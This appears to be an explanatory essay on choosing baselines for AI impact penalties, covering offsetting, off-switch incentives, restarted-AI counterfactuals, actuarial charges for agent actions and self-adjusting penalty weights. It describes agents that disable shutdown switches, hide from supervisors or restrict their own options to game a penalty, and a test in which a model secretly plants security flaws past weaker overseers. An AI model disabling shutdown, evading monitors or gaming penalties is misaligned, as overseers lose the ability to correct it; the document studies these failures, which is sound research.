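In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues worked through a similar example with a door. An agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whatever it does next. Once it is outside, the open door and the coming gust are part of the default, so it has no reason to go back and close the door. It would have a reason if the baseline were the world in which it never left the house, because the vase is intact there.

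Closing the door and braking at the light are both offsetting, since the agent is undoing an effect of its own earlier action. We want the agent to do both, but we don't want a robot to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues say that the difference lies in the purpose of the task. The agent opened the door only to get to the shop, and letting a draught into the hall was not part of its task. The robot, however, took the vase off the belt in order to save it.

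Neither the inaction baseline nor the stepwise baseline contains information about which effects people wanted. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to undo all of its effects, including the wanted ones. The stepwise baseline removes that reason, so the agent also has no reason to prevent a delayed harm from its earlier actions. The starting-state baseline produces the right behavior in all three examples, but in the sushi example it makes the agent take people's food away.

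### Putting the purpose into the reward

Krakovna and colleagues recommend going back to a baseline that branches off when the agent starts work, and using the reward to prevent harmful offsetting. The agent would earn a reward in every state where the task remains done, such as at each step on which the vase is safe. They don't expect a designer to list everything the agent should leave alone, but they think it's reasonable to expect the designer to describe what the task is supposed to achieve.

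The method in their paper uses this kind of baseline. It rewards the agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks, but only up to the level of a reference agent that has done nothing since the start. If the agent would need n steps for a future task and the reference agent would need m, the credit for that task is the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ. The agent gains nothing by saving a dish that someone would have eaten anyway, because the reference agent can't use that dish either. In the Sushi environment, the agent interfered once per episode without the reference agent and never with it. When a neural network estimated the values, adding the reference agent reduced the average from 0.64 interferences per episode to 0.05. These results support the method's handling of interference, but the experiments didn't include the door, so they don't test its handling of delayed harm.

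Chance causes a further difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into the room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent shouldn't stop the person on those occasions, and it shouldn't break the vase on the others. Comparing the real world with an average of the two outcomes would give the wrong answer in both cases, so the comparison world needs to have the same chance events as the real one. A simulator can do this by rerunning events with the same random numbers, but the researchers say it is unclear how anyone could do it outside a simulation.

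Krakovna also suggested a fix for designers who can only reward an event, such as the vase leaving the belt. The inaction baseline restarts from the current state each time the agent receives a reward. After the rescue, the baseline has the vase safely on the floor, so putting it back on the belt would count as a new deviation. The car gets no reward until it reaches B, so the baseline at the red light still has the car parked at A. The agent needs rollouts at each reset and at the end of the episode. Otherwise, a harm already on its way when the reward arrived would become part of the new baseline, and the agent would not be penalized for it.

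This works only if rewards are rare and come when part of the task is finished. Designers often add small bonuses for progress to help an agent learn. If they gave the car a bonus for getting up to speed, the baseline would restart with the car already moving, and the agent would have no reason to stop at the light.

Lindner and colleagues object to rewarding every state in which the task remains done. Such a state can have harmful side effects, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it accept those effects. For example, a robot that received a steady reward for keeping a vase intact might lock the room and keep everyone out. Many tasks, such as tending a greenhouse, also have no moment of completion, and the robot receives its reward a little at a time. Resetting the baseline at each reward doesn't help here either, because a baseline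 that resets at almost every step is practically the same as the stepwise baseline.

Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that offsetting was still an unsolved problem. They suggested using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The designer would mark the goal, and the agent would leave the goal's consequences alone but could undo its own other effects. In the shopping example, the open door comes before the goal and so isn't a consequence of it, which means the agent could close it. This method requires a correct graph and a task with a definite goal, and they didn't resolve how to handle other kinds of task.

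Naiff and Goel describe a compromise that needs no graph. The agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares the whole plan with doing nothing over the same steps. Setting off, braking and driving on would then be one plan, and it would leave the pedestrian as safe as staying parked. The agent could still undo its own work within that period, but it would have no reason to take down a footbridge it had repaired years before. A longer period catches more of the delayed harm but leaves more room for the wrong kind of offsetting. I find this compromise more convincing than either pure baseline, because people mostly want a machine to tidy up after itself at once and to leave old changes alone.

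### When a pause means a crash

Doing nothing is a poor baseline for a driver on a winding road, though all these repairs assume it is a sensible one. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out, in the paper that recommended the stepwise baseline, that a driver who pauses at any moment on such a road will crash. An agent that spills coffee in the car gets no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash. More generally, the worse the result of a pause, the more damage the agent can do without penalty.

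Starting the baseline at the beginning of the trip helps if the car was parked then. But Lindner and colleagues note that an agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving, and in that case the inaction baseline also begins with a crash. Krakovna and colleagues thought following the road would be a better default than a pause, but that default applies only to driving, and they wanted a definition that would suit any task.

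Later papers replace the pause in different ways. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies the same sum of absolute differences to language-model agents, but replaces the Q-values with scores from several overseers and the no-op with a designated conservative action. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) makes attainable utility one of five terms that an agent weighs in strict order of priority, below obedience and honesty but above the task itself. Nayebi compares each action with a purely symbolic inaction that leaves the world exactly as it is and that the agent can't choose.

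For a moving car, Nayebi's reference would be a frozen world, with the car still on the road and the coffee still in the cup. The agent would therefore be penalized for the spill and, at the red light, for hitting the pedestrian. But if other people were also acting, it would be penalized for the changes they made during that step too, which would again give it a reason to interfere with them.

Rohin Shah, who led the study with the toy trains, suggested comparing an agent's action with "what the human expected the agent to do" instead. He and Krakovna were discussing what makes an event feel like an impact to the person it affects. Shah pointed out that under the stepwise baseline, every other driver on the road has an enormous impact on you simply by staying awake, because if they all lost consciousness, there would be crashes everywhere and you would be stuck in traffic. But people expect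 ordinary driving, and would notice an impact only if somebody passed out at the wheel.

Krakovna answered that the ordinary inaction baseline would compare each driver with one who had never left the garage. Shah also found this odd, because the roads in that baseline would always be empty, so you would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour. It is also hard to say when a person's "episode" begins. Krakovna objected to using expectations because they are counterfactuals too and take a lot of work to elicit. Someone may not even have a definite expectation. A person surprised by a friend's behaviour often feels a moment later that it was predictable.

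Shah agreed that there was no clear way to turn the idea into code, and had offered it as an account of what people mean by impact, not as a penalty. It does handle the coffee case, since passengers expect a driver to take bends without spilling anything. But it would have a serious flaw as a penalty, because once people learned to expect a certain car to run red lights, the car could keep running them without being penalized.

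### Paying to have fewer options

Stuart Armstrong found a problem that better driving defaults wouldn't solve. A robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a blue button eight steps away, and its only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button. The robot starts seven steps from the red button, passes within three steps of it on the direct route, and ends seven steps from it again. At a distance of n steps, the red button is worth γⁿ to the robot, so each step nearer or farther away brings a small penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a weight of 1, these penalties add up to 2 × (0.9³ − 0.9⁷), or about 0.50. The blue button is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, at the start, so the robot does better by staying where it is.

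Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south, towards the red button, for the next twelve steps. (The distances are Armstrong's, while the discount factor and the twelve steps are invented.) It would then need at least fifteen steps to reach the red button, whether it spends the next step walking or waiting. The penalty for blocking itself is 0.9⁷ − 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.27. The robot then incurs no further penalty as it walks to the blue button, so it ends up 0.16 better off than if it had not blocked itself.

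The block only stops the robot from going to the red button, which it was never going to do. The robot then takes the route that the penalty had deterred, and all it gains from the block is a different comparison for the penalty. Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to restrict its own choices later, and warns that such an agent's surroundings could drain its reward and give nothing in return.

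The other baselines have the same weakness. Under both the starting-state and the inaction baseline, the comparison robot stays seven steps from the red button, and the real robot is penalized whenever it could get there sooner. It can therefore avoid the penalty by making sure that it can't. Armstrong traced the cause to the deviation measure, which depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions. A penalty that depended only on the state of the world would give the agent no reason to restrict its actions. But Armstrong added that the distinction between state and actions is partly a matter of labels, because a designer can record "unable to move south" as part of the state instead of removing a move from the list of actions.

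Delegating to another agent can also make the penalty ineffective. Naiff and Goel explain that a measure of what the first agent itself can do may leave out what the other agent does.

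## An off switch: when doing nothing means being shut down

The agents in the earlier examples could pause and carry on afterwards, but sometimes an agent that pauses will be shut down before it can resume. Suppose a factory robot is painting vases the wrong colour and a supervisor is walking over to switch it off. If the robot does nothing, the supervisor will soon switch it off, so any prediction of what follows from doing nothing has to include the shutdown. Turner and colleagues paid particular attention to this case because they had in mind designers who correct mistakes by stopping the agent and changing its reward function.

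### Losses and gains

A robot that is off can do nothing, so relative reachability and attainable utility both count a shutdown as about the largest possible change. The penalty can make the robot resist shutdown or accept it, depending on whether the shutdown happens in the baseline or in the actual outcome being compared with it.

Under the starting-state baseline, the robot in the comparison world is on. If the real robot lets the supervisor switch it off, it loses all its abilities and incurs a large penalty. Staying on incurs no penalty unless the robot has to break something to do so.

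The robot in the comparison world ends up off under both the inaction baseline and the stepwise baseline with rollouts. Accepting shutdown matches the baseline, so it incurs no penalty. A robot that stays on gains ability relative to the one in the comparison world, but a penalty that counts only losses ignores that gain. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that hides in the factory. It breaks nothing, gives up no options, and can still collect its task reward. If the penalty counts all changes, the robot is penalized heavily for hiding.

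This is why attainable utility counts gains as impact, even though nobody minds an agent getting better at what its designers want. The same rule discourages the robot from switching itself off when nobody has asked it to, because doing nothing would then leave it running.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains can discourage an agent from making improvements that people want. It also gave the car at the red light a second penalty for braking. A designer who counts only losses removes that second penalty but lets the robot hide.

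### A penalty of 1 instead of 250

Counting gains isn't enough if the agent looks only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues show this with a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is on. The agent shuts down for good unless it disables the switch at one of the first two steps.

If it disables the switch at the first step, it can collect 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) on this goal. If it pauses instead, it can still disable the switch at the second step, and the Q-value, which measures the best the agent could do, assumes that it will. Turner and colleagues put the value of pausing at γ/(1 − γ). The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore

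1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) = 1.

(The agent is also on while it pauses. Counting that step would raise the value of pausing to 1/(1 − γ) and bring the penalty down to 0, which only makes the problem worse.)

The relevant comparison is between staying on and being off. Being off is worth 0, so the difference is the full value of staying on, which is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with the paper's discount factor of 0.996. The one-step penalty misses nearly all of this difference because it compares disabling the switch now with disabling it a moment later.

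Rollouts fix this by having the agent pause after its first action in both predictions. In one, it disables the switch, then pauses, and is still on at the end. In the other, it pauses twice and shuts down. The auxiliary goal is worth 250 at the end of the first prediction and 0 at the end of the second, so the penalty is 250. The rollout only has to be long enough to include the shutdown.

Dividing by the value of a pause (249) and multiplying by the paper's weight of 0.67 gives a penalty for disabling the switch of about 0.003 without rollouts and 0.67 with them. Finishing the task is worth only 0.33 after its own penalty, so disabling the switch benefits only an agent without rollouts.

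### Two papers, one switch

In Turner and colleagues' off-switch grid, the agent can't reach its goal unless it disables the switch within two steps. The best it can do is therefore to leave the switch alone and fail the task, for a hidden score of 0 instead of −1. Krakovna and colleagues reused this environment in their comparison. The table gives the results for relative reachability and attainable utility, with a dash where a paper has no result.

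| Baseline | What counts | Krakovna and colleagues | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | losses only | leaves switch alone | – |
| Starting state | all changes | leaves switch alone | disables it |
| Inaction | losses only | disables it | disables it |
| Inaction | all changes | leaves switch alone | leaves switch alone |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | losses only | – | disables it |
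| Stepwise, with rollouts | all changes | – | leaves switch alone |
| Stepwise, no rollouts | all changes | – | disables it |

The two papers agree about the inaction baseline, and the results match what the definitions predict. But the results depend on how the designer represents being off. Krakovna and colleagues note that the pattern did not hold in an older test from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

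They disagree about the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible, so the penalty protected it as it would protect a vase. Turner and colleagues attribute their agent's failure to delayed effects, as in the one-step example. But their starting-state agent used rollouts, so a simpler explanation is that the agent was on at the start and disabling the switch kept it on.

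The disagreement could come from several differences in set-up, including the weight on the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the best. Turner and colleagues used 0.67, but report that their starting-state agent also left the switch alone at weights above 1. At those weights, the penalty for finishing the task is larger than the reward, so the agent has little reason to stay on. Krakovna and colleagues could easily have ended up with a penalty that strong when they picked the best weight.

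The methods also differ in when the agent is penalized for the shutdown. Turner and colleagues' agent predicted what would follow if it kept pausing, so it incurred a penalty for the coming shutdown while it could still prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues used no rollouts with this baseline, and in their version a shutdown ends the episode and stops further penalties. An agent that disables the switch keeps incurring penalties for the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal is worth 50 and takes ten more steps to reach, and that a disabled switch counts as a deviation of 0.5 on each step. With a penalty weight of 30, the penalties total 150, so the agent does better to let the episode end. With a weight of 3, they total 15, so it disables the switch.

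Neither paper tested these explanations against each other. But if irreversibility protected the switch, the good result is weak evidence about a robot that can hide, since hiding is easy to reverse.

### Paid to stay on

One proposed repair for the red-light problem was to compare both braking and pausing with the current state, reasoning that hitting a pedestrian changes more than stopping a car does. Turner liked the idea but warned that it gives an agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown. The agent is on now and could stay on, so being switched off would count as an enormous loss. The person who proposed the comparison had expected that an agent would change least by letting itself be shut down. That would be true if the penalty were based on a description of the room, where a robot that has stopped moving looks much like one that hasn't, but not if it were based on what the robot can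 do.

The reward can create the same incentive. To prevent harmful offsetting, Krakovna proposed rewarding the agent at every step for which its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that such an agent keeps receiving reward after it has finished, and so has a reason to prevent shutdown. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250, while shutting down after ten more steps is worth about 10.

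This objection assumes that the reward stops when the agent is shut down. A rescued vase is just as safe when the robot that rescued it is off, so a designer could keep counting the vase in the reward after shutdown. Nayebi does something similar in a multi-round model, where the state after shutdown has its own value in every round.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a stranger way for the same behaviour to arise. If people want an agent to shut down, and it earns some reward for each step towards doing so, it may stay on to keep collecting that reward. For example, a robot that should put its tools away and then switch itself off might keep putting tools away instead of switching off.

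Nayebi's design avoids Turner's objection by applying the comparison to the off switch instead of the agent. One of its five terms measures how likely the agent would be to shut down if it waited and a person told it to, and penalizes any change in that probability from its present value. The baseline is still the current state, but the term preserves people's ability to turn the agent off, so the robot would presumably be penalized for hiding from its supervisor. A separate term, with the highest priority, rewards the agent for waiting for approval and penalizes it for switching itself off.

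The version with many rounds also tracks gradual loss of control, on a meter from 0 to 1. Each action other than shutdown raises the meter by an amount the designer chooses, plus some noise. An action counts as safe only if it doesn't raise the expected reading above what a pause would give. How strict the rule is therefore depends on the number the designer assigns to a pause. If it is 0, the rule excludes any action that carries any risk, including most useful ones.

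To judge whether people benefit overall, Nayebi uses another comparison, in which the agent is off from the beginning. Each round then has the value of the starting state, so nothing improves. In the no-agent world of Marklund and colleagues, however, people keep working, so an absent agent differs from an idle one. In their toy grid, only the agent's moves change the world once someone has deployed it. An agent that always stayed put would therefore achieve about 4.1, compared with 7.8 if nobody had deployed it. By their measure, the idle agent would have gone nearly half of the way to catastrophe.

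### When people try again

Armstrong and Levinstein use a comparison world in which the AI never starts. This baseline has a weakness too, because people would probably try again. If they did so an hour later, the comparison world would contain the same AI, making the same decisions an hour late. A year on, the two worlds would agree on almost all of the billions of variables in the penalty, so the penalty would be close to 0 even if the AI had seized power in both.

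Waiting longer doesn't necessarily help. If people would wait three months, an AI started today and one started in three months could each build a device timed to go off in the fourth month. Starting a different AI instead doesn't help much either. If the second AI is dangerous, the danger becomes part of the baseline, and if it is safe, the designers could have used it in the first place.

The designers therefore have to arrange for people to leave the AI off. *humans get different counterfactuals*, which Armstrong and Levinstein cite, proposes sending the start signal through two stages. The first blocks it one time in a hundred, and the second blocks it with a tiny probability ε. The AI's baseline is the world in which the second stage blocks the signal. People can't tell which stage blocked it, so they would almost always assume it was the first. If ε is one in a billion, the second stage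 is responsible for about one in ten million blocked signals.

People who saw a one-in-a-billion failure might decide that their whole understanding of the system was wrong and behave erratically. A one-in-a-hundred failure wouldn't surprise them much, and it is likely enough to plan for, so they could commit in advance not to try again immediately.

The commitment also has to last as long as the period over which the AI compares the two worlds, or the delayed device becomes possible again. People have to keep to it and leave a working AI unused even in the one case in a hundred where the first stage fails. And it has to bind everyone who could start the same system, including rivals who might build their own.

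Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest adapting a device from *Acausal trade barriers*, but don't work out how. *Acausal trade barriers* describes two AIs that can't communicate but reason alike. One values paperclips and the other values staples. The paperclip AI can make ten staples or one paperclip, and the staple AI can make ten paperclips or one staple. Since they expect to choose alike, each makes ten of what the other values. The proposed barrier subtracts from each AI's score what it would have expected to score if it had never started. The paperclip AI would have received the ten paperclips anyway, so it now scores 0 for making staples and 1 for making a paperclip.

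The subtraction works there because nobody restarts the missing AI. If somebody did, the replacement would make the one paperclip too, and that choice would also earn 0. So the subtraction seems to depend on the assumption that people won't try again.

Less powerful AIs have this problem too. Naiff and Goel mention an empty string as one way for an AI to do nothing, and a person who gets an empty reply from a chatbot will usually ask again.

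The penalty for disabling an off switch also depends on how long the baseline assumes the agent will stay off. The 250 in Turner and colleagues' example assumes that it stays off for good, but the designers in that example switch an agent off to correct it and start it again. If the rollout included a restart after ten steps, and the restarted agent counted as the same one, the agent would lose only those ten steps on the auxiliary goal by being shut down. The penalty for disabling the switch would fall from 250 to about 10, or roughly 0.03 after the division and the weight, and the agent would again do better by disabling it. To keep the penalty high, the designers have to leave their plan to restart the agent out of the baseline.

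## A software agent about to send an email: choosing a safe default

Like the driver on the winding road, a software agent can do harm by doing nothing. Suppose an agent has to submit a grant application by midnight. If it pauses, the applicant loses the grant. Suppose another agent is moving customer records between database tables, and has deleted half of them from the old table but not yet written them to the new one. If it stops there, those records are lost. An impact penalty that compared each action with a pause would count saving the records as a deviation, and would let the agent do almost anything to records that a pause would have lost anyway.

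Pausing and trying again can also go wrong, because the agent may perform the same action twice, such as charging a customer for the same purchase. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites a finding by Li about agents that can't tell whether an action has gone through. Agents built on leading models repeated the action in 56–74% of episodes in which the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice.

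Kovalenko and Redchych sort an agent's tools into four kinds and give each a rule. Pure tools only calculate, read tools only retrieve information, write tools make changes that can be corrected later, and destructive tools make changes that can't be undone. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it. Before using a destructive tool, the agent must propose the action and wait for the user to confirm it. Small language models learned to do this with the tools they had trained on, but models that never saw the labels for the four kinds did it much less often with unfamiliar tools.

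### Sending or drafting

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes something like an insurance premium for every action. The premium depends on a safe default, which Chen defines as the available action that commits the agent to the least while keeping the same intent. The default for "send email" is "save draft", and the default for "pay invoice" is to draft the payment for approval. For "drop table", which deletes a database table, the default is to log the proposed change without making it.

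The no-op still has a small role in this scheme, which is to determine which actions are penalized. An action is penalized if it would change the outside world in a way that a no-op wouldn't and the agent can't freely and immediately undo that change. Reasoning and drafting text are not penalized.

The charge is the risk of acting minus the risk of the default:

c(a) = ρ(losses if the agent takes action a) − ρ(losses if it takes the safe default).

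Here ρ turns a range of possible losses into one number. Chen's main example is the entropic risk measure, ρ(L) = (1/γ) · log E[exp(γL)], which gives extra weight to rare, large losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sending an email has a 1% chance of costing $10,000, while leaving it as a draft has a 10% chance of costing $1,000 because of the delay. The average loss is $100 either way. But with losses in thousands of dollars and γ = 0.5, the risk is about $1,810 for sending and $125 for drafting, so the charge is about $1,690.

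Unlike a comparison with a harmless pause, this takes the cost of delay into account. If leaving the email as a draft were certain to cost $2,000, the default would be riskier than sending, and the agent could send the email without charge. (Chen sets negative charges to zero, so nobody earns money by reducing risk.)

It also gives the operator, the business running the agent, a reason to want a risky default, since a riskier default lowers the charge. An operator who could choose the default after seeing the charge would choose whichever brought it closest to zero. Chen therefore has the contract fix the default for each action in advance. The operator could still argue for risky defaults during negotiations, so the insurer has to check them before signing.

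Both risks also depend on what the agent does next. Chen assumes the agent follows the same fixed policy after either action, but doesn't specify the policy. If the policy is to send everything in the drafts folder five minutes later, saving a draft leads to nearly the same losses as sending, and the charge almost disappears. The one-step penalty for disabling an off switch failed in the same way.

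### One large transfer and ten small ones

An operator might also try to lower the charge by dividing a risky action into small ones. To prevent this, Chen's insurer keeps a running total of exposure, E, within what Chen calls an underwriting boundary. A boundary might cover one company's transfers in one currency over a rolling period. A function Φ gives the total charge for each level of exposure, and each action pays the increase it causes:

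charge = Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E).

When we add up the charges for a series of actions, the intermediate terms cancel. The total is therefore Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, however many steps there were, a result called the no-splitting theorem.

Suppose Φ(E) is (E/1,000)² dollars. A single transfer of $10,000 costs $100. If the operator makes ten transfers of $1,000, the first costs $1, the second $3, the third $5 and the tenth $19, for the same total of $100. The theorem holds only inside one boundary, as the last two rows show.

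| How the operator moves $10,000 | Total charge |
|---|---|
| One transfer | $100 |
| Ten equal transfers within one boundary | $100 |
| Five transfers in each of two sessions, with separate totals | $50 |
| One transfer by each of ten proxy agents, with separate totals | $10 |

Chen acknowledges that the theorem doesn't stop an operator from opening new sessions, using related companies, acting through other agents or relabelling an action to put it in another category. The contract has to deal with each of these, for example by adding together all accounts under common control. Much of the difficulty therefore shifts from the formula to deciding which actions to count together, as it does when many small projects each do a little harm to the same species.

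The total exposure also has to capture everything about past actions that affects the expected loss, including their order. If an agent switches off the backups and then deletes a week of new records, nobody can recover them, but if it deletes the records first, a backup may still hold a copy. A running total that ignored the order would be the same in both cases.

Another gap between the theorem and the email example is that the theorem is about charges calculated from Φ, not the difference in risk between sending and drafting. Somebody has to choose Φ so that the charges match that difference, and Chen leaves that choice to a companion paper.

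Before each action, a gate compares a cautious estimate of the charge with the remaining budget. If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, the gate blocks the action, substitutes the default or asks a person. With a budget of $60, the gate would allow the first seven transfers, whose charges total $49, and stop the eighth, whose charge is $15. Chen assumes that, with some stated probability, all the estimates are high enough. When they are, the true charges can't exceed the budget. Chen doesn't claim that this improves outcomes overall, and an agent with no safer way to do its job may stop doing it.

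### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Chen's operator has to set a budget, just as the designer of an impact penalty has to set its weight, β. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a way to set the weight while the agent works. Several overseers score both the action and the default, and the penalty adds up the sizes of the differences. The overseers can be smaller language models, safety checks or anything else that produces a number, so nobody has to compute attainable utilities.

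After each action, the system learns its loss ℓ, a number between 0 (harmless) and 1, and changes the weight:

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

The designer chooses α, the acceptable average loss, and η, the size of the adjustments. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, one fully harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel out one fully harmful action.

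The researchers proved that after n actions the average loss is at most

α + ((β̄ − β₀)/η + 1)/n,

where β₀ is the starting weight and β̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. If β̄ is 3 and β₀ is 0, the bound is about 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.4% after 3,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary has arranged. But it assumes that the default is always harmless and that someone can measure the loss after every action. The researchers show that a bounded delay in reporting losses does little damage to the guarantee.

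The test of the method used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three repairs for each problem, spending a different amount of effort on each. On average, it had secret instructions half the time to put a security flaw in the most thorough repair. The default was the repair made with the least effort, for which the agent never had such instructions. Ten overseers using a weaker model each saw the proposed repair and four random files.

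| Rule for choosing a repair | Repairs with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets but solved considerably fewer problems as a result. With a 5% target, it solved only 2.3 percentage points more than an agent that always chose the default. However, the default was itself a quick attempt at the repair. Doing nothing would have solved no problems, because an unrepaired program still fails the tests.

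The researchers also tried four ways of choosing the default, and with a target of 10% the rate of planted flaws stayed between 9.8% and 11.1%. This narrow range is only limited reassurance, because the weight adjusts until the rate of harm is near the target. A poor default is more likely to show up as unsolved problems, which this comparison didn't report.

The second test used text adventure games with no option to do nothing. The default was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that number. The default therefore counted as harmless by definition, even when every option was bad. In one game, with a target of 15%, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with no drop in reward. In another, with a target of 10%, it fell from 30.0% to 8.2%, but the reward also fell by about a quarter.

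A self-adjusting weight is most useful when conditions change. In one test, the share of repairs with secret instructions jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. With a target of 5%, the rate of accepted flaws in that period was 6.1%, compared with 18.2% under a majority vote whose threshold also adjusted. But the rule keeps lowering the weight after harmless actions, so it tends to become more permissive until something goes wrong. I would not want to use it alone for an agent that could delete a hospital's records. The researchers say controlling a long-run average is a poor fit for very rare catastrophes.

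### What refusing costs

If the default is always safe, an agent could take it every time. Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, measured what an agent loses by always refusing to act. CIVeX is a program that checks an agent's proposed actions before they run, to catch those that look good in past records for misleading reasons. For example, databases with a certain index might have been fast only because engineers added the index at quiet times.

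The benchmark consists of 1,890 simulated decisions about databases, servers and software, with roughly equal numbers of helpful and harmful actions. An agent that carries out an action gains points equal to the benefit or loses points equal to the harm, with a small penalty for acting in either case. An agent that refuses gains points equal to the harm avoided or loses 0.3 times the benefit missed.

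| Method | Average score, moderately misleading records | Average score, deliberately misleading records |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 2.90 | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 2.29 | 2.23 |
| Always refuse | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| Always act | −0.64 | −0.03 |

Always refusing was much better than always acting, but it earned only about half the best possible score in the first setting and about a third in the second. The gap depends on the scoring rule. If a missed benefit counted as much as an equal harm, the published averages imply that always refusing would score only about 0.6 in the first setting. If the benchmark measured change from a world where the agent did nothing, always refusing would score 0. Rovai tried 20 combinations of weights and costs, and CIVeX outscored always refusing in all of them.

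CIVeX can also recommend an experiment if the action is reversible and cheap. When the records were deliberately misleading, it did better than always refusing only because of these experiments, and without them it also refused every action. The benchmark supplied ideal experimental data, which a real company would have to pay for and might not be able to get. Even so, a small reversible trial may often be a better default than acting or refusing, because the agent learns something from it.

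### An allergic reaction

So far, the default has been a way to control an agent. Researchers also disagree about whether it belongs in the definition of harm. Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action, once we know its outcome, as

the expected value of max(0, U(outcome of the default action) − U(actual outcome)),

where U is the affected person's utility, a number for how well off they are. In words, harm is how much better off the person would have been under the default, and it is 0 if they would have been no better off. Benefit is the same difference in the other direction. The expected gain from an action, compared with the default, is then its expected benefit minus its expected harm. A cautious agent can give the harm extra weight. This looks like an impact penalty, but it requires knowing what the person wants, which designers of impact penalties had hoped to avoid.

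An example with an AI investment assistant shows how a default can improve an agent's choices. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take about $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a $100 loss becomes a $2,000 loss. One that penalises variation in the return may reduce or cancel the investment, but never chooses the $10, because the trade doesn't reduce the variation. Richens and colleagues use leaving the investment as Alice made it as the default. Losses that the market would have caused anyway then don't count as harm by the assistant, and an assistant that gives enough weight to harm takes the $10.

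Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to using a default action. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, though without doing anything wrong. They also think the obvious default is the treatment in the guidelines, but under that default the harm is zero, because the doctor did exactly that. The prescription would count as harm if the default were no treatment.

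They instead propose a default utility, a level of wellbeing. An action harms someone if they end up below that level and if taking that action rather than an alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. If the level is the patient's condition before treatment, the allergic reaction is a harm whatever the guidelines recommend. The level can vary with custom, so failing to tip a waiter harms them in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

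Richens and colleagues replied that a default is only a point of comparison, not a recommendation. Any action is harmless compared with itself, and someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient probably wants a comparison with no treatment. They also gave an example that is a problem for using a default utility. Alice has no duty to give Bob her golf clubs and decides to keep them. Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's wellbeing after it. But then Alice harmed him too, since giving him the clubs would have prevented the robbery. Using a default action avoids this problem, because Alice's default is to keep her clubs.

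I think the reply's logic is right, but it relies on choosing the default to suit the question, sometimes after the harm has happened. Chen's contract is meant to prevent that. If an insurer and a hospital had agreed in advance that the guideline treatment was the default, the charge for prescribing the drug would be zero, however dangerous the drug was. A default utility also has to be fixed in advance, and people may find it harder to agree on what a patient is entitled to than on what a doctor normally does.

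### Handing the decision to a person

Vanessa Kosoy proposed another baseline in a 2021 blog post, which Marklund and colleagues describe. Kosoy's agent can hand the decision to a human at every step, and the baseline is how well things would be expected to go if it always did. For an email assistant, this means a person decides about every message, including the grant application due at midnight. The assistant has to do better than that person would, rather than just better than sending nothing.

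This baseline is demanding when the person is competent and has time. It differs from the no-agent world of Marklund and colleagues, where nobody is answering an assistant's questions. If those interruptions burden the person, a designer has to include that burden in the baseline, or always asking will look better than it is.

Sometimes there isn't time to ask. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds, but its design standard allows the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, injuring Bob less badly than the collision would have. Bob says he could have swerved in time if the car had alerted him.

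If the default level is that Bob is unhurt, their definition counts him as harmed either way. They also define strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not have left him worse off. If the model of the situation includes only the fence and doing nothing, the car didn't strictly harm Bob, because doing nothing would have led to the collision. If the model also includes alerting Bob, an option the manufacturer had left out, and Bob is right about his driving, then the car did strictly harm him.

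## A refinery and a chain of dams: "no action" for something already running

Doing nothing is hard to define when a public agency reviews something already running, just as it is for the driver of a moving car. An agency that manages a forest or is about to renew a dam's licence has to decide whether "no action" means carrying on or stopping.

### Carrying on or not building

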